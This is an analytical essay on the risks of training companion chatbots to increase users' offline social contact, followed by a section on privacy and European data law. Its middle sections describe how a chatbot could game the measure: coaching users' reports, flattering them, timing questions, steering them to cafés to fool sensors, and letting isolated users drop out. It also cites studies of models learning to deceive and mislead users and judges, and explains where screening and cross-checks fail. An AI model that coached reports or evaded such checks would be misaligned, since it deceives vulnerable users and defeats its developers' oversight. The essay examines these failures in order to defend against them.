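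Hinge can measure offline contact more easily than a chatbot developer can. It introduced the two people, so if they went on a date, there is little doubt about what led to it. Users can also report whether a date happened more easily than they can estimate their hours of contact in a week, and Hinge asks both people, so it can compare their answers. Even so, when Hinge (2025) described the benefits of a new recommendation algorithm, it reported a double-digit increase in matches. Hinge may track dates privately, but it can count matches without asking anybody.

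Couchsurfing, a website where travellers find hosts with a spare bed, came closer to measuring contact itself. Tristan Harris describes the calculation in his talk *How better tech could protect us from distraction*. The company took the number of days a guest and host spent together, estimated the hours, and asked both how positive the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website. If a guest and host enjoyed ten hours together after spending three hours between them on the site, the result would be seven hours. Couchsurfing called this net "orchestrated conviviality". RadicalxChange's short biography *Joe Edelman* credits him with developing the site's measures of this kind.

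The measure subtracts time spent on the product, so a company can't improve its score by keeping people on the site. A chatbot developer who did the same would remove the reward for long conversations, but would also penalise the model for an hour spent teaching someone Spanish.

Harris describes the result as hours that would never have existed without Couchsurfing. This assumes that the guest and host would not otherwise have spent time together, which is reasonable for two strangers. It is less reasonable to assume that they would have had no social contact with anyone else, because the host might have spent the evening with friends and the guest might have met people at a hostel. Couchsurfing used the figure to judge its own success, and nothing in Harris's account suggests that the company trained an algorithm on it.

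### Why steps are easier

| System | Outcome | Delay | What the outcome affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | Steps recorded by a wristband | 30 minutes | Whether to send the next suggestion |
| PEARL | Steps relative to the person's usual count | 24 hours | The next day's message |
| We Met | Both people's answers about one date | A few days | Whom the app recommends |
| Couchsurfing | Hours enjoyed together, less time on the site | The length of the visit | The company's view of its own success |
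| A chatbot rewarded for contact | Hours with other people, or another of the measures above | A week or more | Replies to all users |

A wristband counts steps all day without any input from the user. It makes mistakes, such as counting hand movements as steps, but they are small compared with the difference between a walk and an afternoon on the sofa. Missing data are also easier to spot in step counts than in records of social contact. PEARL excluded anyone who didn't have at least seven days a month with 500 steps or more, assuming that a person wearing the device would normally take at least 500 steps a day. No such rule exists for social contact, because when a day has no recorded contact, the user may simply have seen nobody.

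When a chatbot suggests a walk, people can also go immediately and alone. Someone who decides to see a friend has to find one who is free, and may not meet them until the following week. Whether they meet depends partly on the friend, who has never used the chatbot. Another 300 steps also have much the same value for most inactive adults, but another hour of company could be a relief to one person and a burden to another.

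PEARL's algorithm also had only twelve options, so it used each often enough to learn from the results. A chatbot can write any sentence, and replies longer than a few words rarely occur twice. The developer has to sort replies into kinds before the chatbot can learn what works, and a developer who chooses the wrong kinds will miss the ones that matter.

### What a simulation can show

Because trials with real users are slow, some researchers use simulated users instead. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a paper by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, simulates a user whose loneliness drifts over time. Comfort helps this user in the short term, but repeated comfort causes harm that accumulates. The researchers trained some agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term well-being. The engagement-trained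 agents learned to provide immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state.

A much simpler invented example shows how this happens. A user's underlying loneliness starts at 10, and each day the agent either comforts him or encourages him to see someone. Comforting him lowers the loneliness he feels that day by 3 but raises the underlying level by 0.2. Encouraging him to see someone lowers the loneliness he feels that day by only 1 but also lowers the underlying level by 0.2.

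| Felt loneliness | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort every day | 7 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Encouragement every day | 9 | 8 | 3.2 |

An agent that learns from each day's relief will always choose comfort, because comfort brings more relief that day (3 versus 1). An agent that learns from the whole month will choose encouragement, even though comfort looks better for the first five days.

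The result depends entirely on the 0.2. If neither reply has a lasting effect, comfort is better every day and both agents choose it. Adorno and colleagues likewise built the harm of repeated comfort into their simulation, so the simulation can't be evidence that the harm exists. It shows that if comfort does have a delayed harm, an agent trained on engagement won't detect it. The size of that harm in real users has to be measured, and the trials so far have run for only a few weeks.

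*Machine Love* (2023) describes an earlier simulation in which agents move around an environment looking for ways to meet their needs, including a need to belong. When an optimiser redesigned the environment to maximise engagement, engagement and flourishing rose together at first. The optimiser then filled the environment with sources of belonging that were eye-catching but barely satisfying, and flourishing fell. If real products behave this way, a study done early in training could correctly find that engagement is a good proxy for well-being, and further training could then make the proxy fail.

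Simulations are more useful for testing a training method than for learning about people. Liao and colleagues built simulated users from the data of the first HeartSteps trial and tested their algorithm on them before using it in the second trial. A chatbot developer could do the same, giving simulated users a known effect of 0.15, delaying the measure by a week, and adding enough noise to lower its reliability to 0.5. The developer could then check whether rewarding individual conversations finds the replies that helped. If the method can't find the known effect, it is unlikely to find one in real users. Success would be less informative, because simulated users have only the complications the developer included.

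## How a model could raise the measure without raising contact

One complication that a developer could easily leave out of a simulation is that a chatbot can change what users say about their contact without changing the contact. Suppose a man mentions on Thursday that he has nothing planned for the weekend. The chatbot might give either of two replies:

- Reply A suggests that he ask his old flatmate round. The flatmate comes for half an hour, and on Sunday the man reports half an hour more contact than he otherwise would have. His phone's microphone picks up most of the conversation and records 0.4 hours.
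- Reply B tells him that he is doing better than he thinks and that any time among people is good for him. He stays in, but on Sunday he remembers a long wait at the barber's and an afternoon in the launderette, and reports two hours more. His phone records no change.

Reply A changes his report by changing his contact, while Reply B changes the report directly. Report coaching means influencing what a user reports, or what sensors record, without improving the contact itself.

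### Why training rewards both

The developer has one number for the week, which combines both effects:

change in the measure = change in contact + change in reporting

A common form of reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights like this:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the reply more likely

The formula doesn't depend on how a reply earned its reward. Reply B gets a bigger push than reply A because 2 is more than 0.5. If the model occasionally writes something like reply B for an ordinary reason, such as cheering the man up, training will make such replies more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone and has no information about the questionnaire.

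This can happen quickly. Suppose the model starts by writing reply B once for every thousand times it writes reply A, and each round of training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(0.5 × 1.5), or about 2.1. Here 0.5 is an invented learning rate and 1.5 is B's lead over A in hours. After ten rounds, the model writes B about 64% of the time.

Noise makes the problem worse. If users' weekly hours have a standard deviation of 10, then even with a perfectly reliable measure, a developer needs about 6,300 users per group to detect reply A's half hour and only about 390 to detect reply B's two hours. Coaching is also likely to have the larger effect, because a user can report an extra hour just by reading the question more generously, while spending one with a friend depends on the friend being free.

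AI researchers study the general form of this problem as reward tampering, in which a system changes the process that produces its reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three kinds: rewriting the code that calculates the reward, influencing the users whose feedback trains a reward model, and manipulating the reward's inputs. A chatbot normally can't change the code, but it talks to the users, who carry the phones that supply the inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses causal diagrams to explain why an ordinary reward-maximising system may have an incentive to tamper, since tampering can bring it more reward than doing the intended task.

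A possible incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) examines systems that could gain by changing users' interests. It points out that such tampering can happen only if a system is able to learn it, and that a system able to learn it may still not do so. *REALab* (2020) contrasts a drastic kind of tampering, replacing a rating mechanism with one that always gives top marks, with a milder kind, shifting a user's average rating by directing their attention. The drastic kind may be easier to restrict in advance. Reply B is the milder kind, since it only directs the man's attention to the barber's and the launderette.

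### Forms of coaching

The simplest way is to suggest a generous answer. Suppose a user says she has to fill in her weekly form on social contact and can't remember what she did. The chatbot answers, "It sounds like such a full week! You had your sister on Tuesday, and all those people at work." She had planned to report six hours but reports eight. A reminder can make a report more accurate if she had forgotten a dinner, but a reward for higher numbers favours reminding her of what she left out and not of what she counted twice.

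A chatbot can also change what users count as social contact. A man writes that he has spoken to nobody all day except the woman at the till, and the chatbot replies, "That counts, and so does talking to me." After a month of this, he reports conversations at shop counters, in online forums and with the chatbot itself. But some users do need correcting. A migrant who leaves out her video calls home would give a better answer if the chatbot told her to include them. If the developer measures loneliness instead of hours, it is even harder to tell useful corrections from misleading ones, because a person who comes to believe that he is well connected may actually feel less lonely.

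If the chatbot decides when to ask about a user's social life, it can pick moments when she is likely to report more contact. A user writes late on Saturday that she has just got in from a party, and the chatbot replies, "How lovely! How sociable has your week been?" When she complains on Wednesday about another empty evening, it doesn't ask. Even if all her answers are honest, their average will overstate her social contact.

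The chatbot can also strengthen a user's wish to please it. It might write to a lonely man, "I was so proud of you for going out last week. I do worry when you're on your own." The following Sunday, he reports three hours of social contact although he has gone nowhere. The harm could go beyond a false number, because he may also stop telling the chatbot that he is lonely.

If the measure comes from phone sensors, the model can raise it by prompting users to spend time near other people without interacting with them. Suppose a user says that he is bored at home, and the chatbot suggests, "Take me to that café on the corner and we'll carry on there." He sits there alone for an hour, talking to the chatbot through his earphones. His location data show a new place, his phone detects fifteen other people's devices, and its microphone picks up voices at the next table, so almost every passive signal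 goes up. Going out may well do him some good, but a developer who wanted to protect his contact with other people would be rewarding the chatbot use that displaces it.

A model could also push people into shallow or unwanted contact, and those hours would be real. Suppose the chatbot writes on a Sunday afternoon, "You're at six hours this week, two below your usual. Who could you ring?" One user rings a cousin, who is cooking, and they talk for ten minutes about nothing much. A woman who has just left an abusive partner might get the same message and ring him, because he may be the person most eager to pick up. Both calls would raise the count, and the users' reports and the sensor data would be accurate. Only asking her whether she wanted the call would show the difference.

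Finally, the average rises if isolated users leave. Suppose eight users have 12 hours of contact a week and two have 2 hours, so the average is 10. One of the two tells the chatbot at 2 a.m. that he has nobody to talk to. It replies, "I can't help with that, but there are helplines you could try," and he deletes the app. If the other isolated user also leaves, the average becomes 12, though nobody's contact has increased. Scoring each user against their own past doesn't prevent this, because the model still scores higher if a user whose social life is collapsing leaves before answering the questionnaire.

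A commercial product has already had a version of this problem. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes how the company trained its programming model on the work of real users. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. A companion app could likewise assign a low score whenever a user leaves, but this would also penalize the model when people leave because they have made friends and no longer need it.

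### What models trained on feedback have learned

There is no chatbot trained on offline contact to study, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. The closest is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been trained to avoid harmful replies, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ones that the simulated users had rated especially well or badly, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

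One experiment is a good analogy for reported contact because users rated what they believed had happened. They asked a chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave the chatbot better ratings if it encouraged them, which it learned to do. When Williams and colleagues reduced these users to 2% of the total, the model still learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training with this 2% did not change the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

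Selective coaching would be very hard to detect in a measure of contact. Suppose 2% of users are suggestible, and the model gets each of them to report two extra hours while leaving everyone else alone. The average report rises by 0.04 hours, and a developer would need about a million users per group to detect that. Training can pick up the pattern with about 20,000 users per group, because the relevant comparison is among the suggestible users and needs only about 390 of them per group.

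Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they describe one as unrealistic. When they tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, it was unstable and did not make harmful behaviour significantly worse. A weekly contact score would come after many more steps than that. The delay that keeps present methods from teaching a model to increase contact might also keep them from teaching it to coach.

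Real people have been misled as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the results were correct. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more if they were right. Training the models raised the judges' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The judges also made more mistakes, accepting 41.0% of wrong answers to reading questions before training and 65.1% after training with one of the two rewards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

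The programming result is more useful for judging defences. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote themselves, which the model had never seen. Its programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied more on testing. The researchers had not set out to produce a misleading model, and a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model built to write flawed code did little better than chance on this one. A developer who looked inside a coaching chatbot for signs of deliberate deception might therefore find nothing. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model misled people far less, so the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

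Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven models of different sizes in three settings adapted from those of Williams and colleagues. Half of the simulated users would reward harmful replies. Larger models exploited these users less when the chatbot acted as a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the two settings where it was a general assistant (0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics).

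Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. The results approached those of the therapy setting only when the researchers also described users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models are better at responding to an explicit warning, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval. People who write in that tone are probably also more likely to distort their answers slightly to please a companion. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for leading models.

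Most of the seven safety benchmarks run before training did not predict which models would become exploitative, and neither did the models' own replies at that stage. One model with four billion parameters showed no increase in exploitative behavior for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smallest models. A developer who checked for coaching only once, early in training, could miss it.

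Their training method offered some protection because it reinforces only replies that the model already produces, and safety training had made harmful replies rare. However, two models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained model did. The protection would probably be weaker against report coaching, because safety training teaches a model not to encourage drug use but hardly discourages it from telling users that they seem to have had a sociable week.

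Learning to coach users could also affect a model's other behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in real training tasks went on to behave worse in unrelated safety tests. The study also found several ways to prevent this, so training on contact would not necessarily have the same effect. The result is still a reason to test models widely after such training.

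### Therapists and rocking phones

People respond to measures in the same way. England's NHS Talking Therapies service treats anxiety and depression, and its patients fill in short symptom questionnaires at each session. The service counts patients as recovered if at least one score was at or above its cut-off when they started and both are below when they finish. For years, the national target was for half of those who finished treatment to recover. A patient who starts at the depression cut-off, with an anxiety score that stays below its own, counts as recovered after changing a single answer from "more than half the days" to "several days".

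Nearly every way a therapy score can improve without the patient recovering has an equivalent for a chatbot. A therapist may remark on how far a patient has come just before she fills in the form, or end the treatment after a good week. The patient may tick the better box because she likes the therapist and doesn't want to seem ungrateful. Patients who leave after one session don't count as having finished, so losing the hardest cases early improves the recovery rate. None of this requires dishonesty, and it is hard to tell how often it happens because a coached score looks the same in the records as a recovery. A therapist has a professional duty to the patient and can see her face, whereas a chatbot company would have to rely on training in place of both, and one bad update would affect every user at once.

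Sensors can be fooled more directly. Online shops sell motorised cradles that rock a phone until its pedometer has counted thousands of steps, and some people use them to collect rewards for walking. The pedometer works correctly, since the phone really is moving. The café visit inflates a measure of contact in the same way, but the man there thinks he has followed a friendly suggestion, whereas people who use the cradles know they are cheating.

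### Can a developer prevent it?

Random assignment controls for colds, holidays and differences between users, but not for a model that coaches users to report more contact. If users of a coaching version report two hours more than users of another, the version did cause the difference, but only in what users reported. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users that relied on self-report to measure contact with real people. That was reasonable because nobody had trained the chatbot on the answers, but the same design would be much weaker for a chatbot trained on them.

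#### A separate party asks

An independent organisation could send users a fixed form outside the app and keep their answers from the chatbot. The chatbot then couldn't choose the wording or timing of the questions, and users who believed it wouldn't see their answers would have less reason to protect its feelings.

If a separate party surveys users about their social contact, the chatbot can't see the answers during a conversation, but the developer still uses them as a reward in training. That training makes the replies that came before high answers more likely. A user who has learned to count a trip to the launderette as social contact will count it on any form, whoever sends it. A separate party also doesn't solve the problems with users who have left or with sensor data.

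#### Hidden timing

If the questionnaire arrives on a random day, a chatbot can't time its encouragement to come just before it. How much this helps depends on how long the effect of the coaching lasts. Suppose reply B adds two hours to a report on the day the user reads it, and the effect halves each day afterwards. A question on a random day in the week starting that day would then pick up 0.57 extra hours on average, more than the 0.5 that reply A adds. If the effect vanished overnight, the average would be 0.29 hours, less than reply A adds.

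A chatbot that flattered the user every day would keep the effect on reported contact near two hours, whenever the survey came. A change in what the user counts as contact may hardly fade at all. Users will also reveal when surveys happen, for example by complaining in the chat that they have just had another one.

#### Checking reports against sensors

Coaching someone's answers doesn't change his phone's location, so the developer can compare his answers with the location data. How the developer combines them matters. In reply C in the table below, the chatbot suggests that the man continue their conversation at the café and adds that being around other people is contact too. He spends an hour there with the chatbot and counts it as contact.

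| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours of real contact | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra hours reported | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Extra hours sensed | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of report and sensor | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower of report and sensor | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap between report and sensor | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Reply B scores higher than reply A on reports alone and on the average of the two measures. Using the lower of the two measures puts A ahead of B, but reply C scores higher than both once the model starts producing it. The two measures also disagree least for C, so a developer who treated disagreement as a sign of coaching would trust C the most.

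Using the lower figure still slows the learning of this trick, because the model is rewarded only when it combines redefining contact with the trip to the café. If it writes each half independently in one of every 100 conversations, both appear together in one of every 10,000. With the learning rate used earlier, reply C needs about 31 rounds to become as common as reply A, while reply B needed about nine. But a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand examples of C every day that training could reinforce.

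The rule also disadvantages users when sensors can't record their social contact. A reply that led a deaf man to spend an evening signing with friends would receive no reward, because the lower figure would be zero. Over time, the model would learn to favour contact that is audible near a phone.

#### Independent interviews

Trained interviewers could phone a random sample of users and ask where they had been over the past few days, who was there and what they talked about. This would expose reply C, since the man would have to name the person he met. It could also detect unwanted calls, if the interviewer asked about them.

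The developer could then use the gap between reports and interviews to estimate how much each version inflates its users' answers. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of five hours across users. By the same formula as before, detecting reply C's extra hour would take about 390 interviews per version, and detecting an inflation of 0.1 hours would take about 39,000. If the model coached only the suggestible 2%, raising the average by 0.04 hours, detection would take about 245,000, which no company is likely to pay for. Interviewing people who show signs of suggestibility would be much cheaper, but the developer would have to know the signs, and the model may be using ones that nobody has thought of.

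Interviews also have gaps. Very isolated people may be the least willing to talk to a stranger for half an hour, and some people may sincerely remember an afternoon in the launderette as more sociable than it was. The developer should also keep the interviews out of the reward. Otherwise the model would be rewarded for anything that changed people's accounts in interviews, and the developer would lose its only independent check.

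#### Rules about the measure

A developer could forbid the chatbot to discuss the questionnaire, or to tell users what counts as contact, and use a second model to screen out conversations that break the rule. The rule would catch a reply such as "that counts, and so does talking to me". It would also stop the chatbot from answering a migrant who asked whether to include her video calls, unless it could refer her to a fixed page of instructions. Anderson and colleagues recommend broader, explicit limits in training on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation.

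Williams and colleagues had a stronger model screen out harmful conversations before training, with discouraging results. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the several versions of the instructions they tried clearly worked best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it made the models look better on standard tests.

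A chatbot that can't mention the form can still coach users' reports in many other ways, such as by saying every Sunday that the user seems to have had a busy week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation in a single one, and most screening examines one conversation at a time. Each Sunday remark would be innocent on its own, so a developer would have to test for the pattern across all users, by comparing how often the chatbot describes people's weeks as sociable with what they had told it.

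A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their thoughts before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A coaching chatbot could similarly give the plausible explanation that it is good for a user to see his week in a positive light.

#### Evaluation only

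The most reliable defence is to keep the measure out of training and use it only to compare users' contact under finished versions of the model. Since no reply is then rewarded for raising the measure, training doesn't encourage coaching, and any that occurs is accidental.

Choosing between versions is still a weak form of optimisation, however. Suppose a company tests twenty versions and releases the one whose users report the most contact. The best of twenty will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. How much of that is real depends on how the versions differ:

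| How versions differ (standard deviation, in hours a week) | Apparent gain of the chosen version | Part of it that is real contact |
|---|---|---|
| Contact by 0.15, coaching by 0.5 | 0.98 hours | 0.08 hours |
| Contact by 0.15, coaching by 0.05 | 0.30 hours | 0.27 hours |

Models not trained on the measure should be closer to the second row, but training on a related signal could move them towards the first. For example, a company that rewarded warmth might get some versions that flatter users about their social lives, and would then pick the ones that flattered most.

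Developers also tend to let the evaluation leak back into training. If a version does badly on contact, the team will look at its conversations, change the training data and test again. After enough attempts, the team will have fitted the model to the measure by hand. Meta trains on one reward model's scores and judges new versions partly with a second reward model, which Nie and colleagues say helps against reward hacking. But both reward models learned from the same annotators' preferences, so they may share blind spots. A second questionnaire would have the same weakness if it asked the same users the same kind of question. A better held-out test would use a different kind of evidence, such as a few hundred interviews that the training team doesn't see until it has chosen a version.

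## Privacy, consent and the law

An interviewer who checks a user's reports has to ask where the user went, whom he saw and what they talked about. The user can refuse to answer, but the people he saw have no say in what he tells the interviewer, and most of them will never hear of the interview. Location tracking, Bluetooth scans and diary prompts also collect information about other people without their consent, and they reveal much more about the user than how much contact he has.

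### What the data give away

A few nights of location data are enough to find someone's home. In *The Influence of Greenspace Exposure on Affect*, Kangarloo, Mote and colleagues (2023) had no addresses for their participants, so they inferred each person's home from night-time locations, much as Saeb and colleagues did. They did this only to exclude time at home from their calculations.

Location data collected to measure social activity also shows where else a person regularly goes. Suppose a company tracks a woman's location to estimate how many hours a week she spends with other people. Her phone is at a mosque at midday on Fridays, at a fertility clinic on three mornings in March, and at a colleague's flat on two nights while her husband is away. The company wanted only the weekly estimate, but its records now point to her religion, her medical treatment and an affair. Some of these conclusions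 could be wrong, since she may work at the mosque or have driven a friend to the clinic, but she can't correct them because she has never seen the records.

| Data | What they can reveal about the user | What they can reveal about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Home, worship, clinic visits, protests, nights away | Where the user's friends live |
| Call and text logs | Calls to a helpline, a lawyer or a cancer ward | Their numbers, and how often they are in touch |
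| Bluetooth | Who is nearby at night, and when that changes | Where their devices were, and at what time |
| Microphone | Hours of talk, and possibly mood from the voice | That they spoke and, in a full recording, what they said |
| Questionnaires and diary prompts | Loneliness, arguments, unhappy relationships | The user's opinion of them |

Governments may want these records too. According to European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, Hungary passed a law in 2025 that restricted Pride events and authorised facial recognition to identify attendees. A chatbot company's location records could also identify attendees, without the need for camera footage.

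Data on social contact can also serve as health data. Zakai and Alharthi (2025), in *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress*, reviewed 28 recent studies. One predicted the severity of social anxiety from movement data, call logs and text messages. Another predicted changes in mood and anxiety from location, movement, screen use and survey answers. Such models often fail on new groups of people, as the tests on four years of student data showed, but even a false record of depression can harm someone if an insurer or employer obtains it.

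Some changes that would make the measure fairer would also make the data more sensitive. To avoid counting a woman's contact with an abusive former partner, the system needs his name or number and a note that she wants him excluded. If he can still get into her phone, he may find that note, or a map of where she has been staying.

People who have never used a chatbot would also appear in the data. Suppose one adult in twenty lets a chatbot company track their social contact. If someone has thirty regular contacts, and each is equally likely to have agreed, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that the company is tracking at least one of them. The company could also learn more by combining several people's records. For example, a woman's boyfriend's phone might detect hers every night until May and then stop. If, in the same week, her sister's call log shows two long calls to her and a friend's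 diary mentions comforting her, the company could work out that the couple have split up, even if she has never had an account.

### Warning people nearby

In a study by Kangarloo and colleagues, participants wore a button, about three inches across, warning others that a phone might record their conversations. The study used data from 2016 on 20 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and a comparison group without mental illness, all from the San Francisco Bay Area. For a week, study phones recorded about five minutes of sound in every thirty, at semi-random times. The researchers didn't tell participants when the phones were recording, because they might have talked differently.

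A phone on this schedule records about four hours a day and would capture at least part of roughly half of all ten-minute chats. Research assistants transcribed only conversations that included the participant. But the phone also recorded other people's conversations, and someone probably had to listen to them to know to leave them out of the analysis.

The button notified people of the recording but did not get their consent. A shopkeeper who reads it can stop talking, but a participant's mother would have to leave her own kitchen to avoid being recorded, and someone on the other end of a phone call can't see it. The button also draws attention to the wearer, who may have to explain to strangers why he is in a study. It may also have had a legal purpose, because California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and someone who has read the button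 can hardly expect confidentiality.

Millions of chatbot users are unlikely to wear a three-inch button to alert the people around them. A classifier that stores only when people talked would record far less about bystanders, but they would have no way of knowing it was running.

### When the chatbot asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, accepts consent only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent obtained by a companion chatbot might not be freely given, even if the user fully understands the request. Suppose a man has talked to the same character every night for a year, and it writes, "I worry when you go quiet. Would you share your location, so I know you're getting out?" He may feel that refusing would hurt it, a pressure he would not feel from the same question on a printed form.

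Training could increase the pressure. If only users who share their data contribute to the reward, the model scores better when sociable users agree and isolated ones drop out. It could learn to encourage sociable users to share and to let isolated users' permission lapse. This would be report coaching through consent, and every answer in the data could still be accurate. As with the questionnaire, a developer could prevent most of it by asking for consent on a fixed form outside the chat.

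Consent is also doubtful when users lose something by refusing. A company might offer long-term memory only to people who share their location, even though the chatbot can remember a conversation without knowing where the user is. Under the GDPR, authorities must take "utmost account" of whether a service depends on consent to data that it doesn't need, so consent obtained this way would probably be invalid. Refusing would also be hardest for people who talk mostly to the chatbot, the group the reward is mainly meant to protect, because they would lose a companion that remembers them.

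For consent to be informed, the form should explain that a user's social life will affect how the chatbot talks to them and to others, that their movements can reveal their health, and that leaving later won't undo the training. It isn't enough to say that the company will use the data "to improve its models".

When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise it for anyone under 16, though member states may lower the age to 13. Parental consent gives a child some protection from the company but does not protect them from their parents. If parents can see a weekly summary of their 14-year-old son's contacts, for example, they might discover that he has a boyfriend, and he could be in trouble. The summary would also include his friends, who are mostly children too, and nobody will have asked their parents for consent.

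Mental illness further complicates consent. In the study by Kangarloo and colleagues, an ethics board reviewed the plan, and a trained research assistant met each person and obtained verbal and written consent. The researchers excluded anyone in a current episode of depression or mania. A company that asks for consent with an on-screen button has none of these safeguards. A person in a manic episode may agree to anything, and a severely depressed person may tap "yes" to get rid of the question. The company can't screen for illness without assessing people's mental health before they have given permission. It could let consent expire every month or two and ask again, which would at least give users a chance to decide when they are well.

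### Who agrees to share

Surveys of smartphone owners generally find that many would refuse to let researchers track them, and that people who worry about privacy are the least willing. Even paid volunteers do not always share their data. Nearly half of those in the deactivation trial did not share their ChatGPT records, and the German study of loneliness and phone use lost call and text data because some participants withheld consent.

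It is less clear whether isolated people agree to tracking more or less often than others. They may be warier of strangers, or they may be glad that somebody is interested. A difference in either direction could mislead a developer. In this invented example, a new version of a chatbot reduces isolated users' offline contact by an hour a week and increases sociable users' by half an hour.

| | Isolated users | Sociable users | All |
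|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| True effect on weekly hours | −1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Share who agree to tracking | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Number in the data | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Effect the developer measures | −1 | +0.5 | +0.18 |

The new version reduces contact on average, but contact appears to increase in the data, which cover only people who agreed to tracking. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the two groups alike only among those people. The developer could give each isolated user's result more weight if it knew how many isolated users had refused, but it has no contact data for people who refused. Asking everybody one anonymous question, such as how many friends they saw last week, would give a rough estimate of that number.

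The developer should also ask for consent before it assigns people to versions of the chatbot. Otherwise, a warm version might persuade more lonely people to share their data than a brisk one does, and the two groups would differ from the start.

### European law

The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal a person's health, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the obvious exception for a chatbot company is explicit consent. The protection also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that it applies when publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation. A log of visits to a mosque or clinic would probably be covered too. A developer that recorded only the total hours a user spent with other people might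 avoid these stricter rules, but not if it used that total to estimate depression.

The company must also state its purpose for collecting the data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. It could not give its advertising business location data collected to measure social contact without a new legal basis. Training a model and comparing two finished versions are different purposes, and users should be able to agree to one without the other.

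Users may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, but the company must normally delete the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Deletion is simple if the company used a person's weekly score only to compare versions of the model. If the score has already changed a model's weights, the company usually can't practically remove its influence. European regulators said in 2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data must be decided case by case.

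A user's consent doesn't cover his friends, so the company needs a separate legal ground for processing data about them. It might claim a "legitimate interest", which it would have to weigh against the friends' rights, but that isn't enough for sensitive data, such as a Bluetooth record that places a friend at a clinic. The company must also tell the friends what it holds unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That exception might cover strangers on a train, but it would apply less easily to a sister whose number is in the call log.

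#### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The package is not yet law. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on 24 November.

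The proposed Article 88bis is the change that matters most for bystanders. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that companies training or using AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data. They would not need consent, even from people who had never been their customers. People could object, but a user's friend is unlikely to if she doesn't know that a chatbot company has data about her. noyb strongly opposes the change, whereas Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the same part of the text as clarifying the legal bases while keeping appropriate safeguards.

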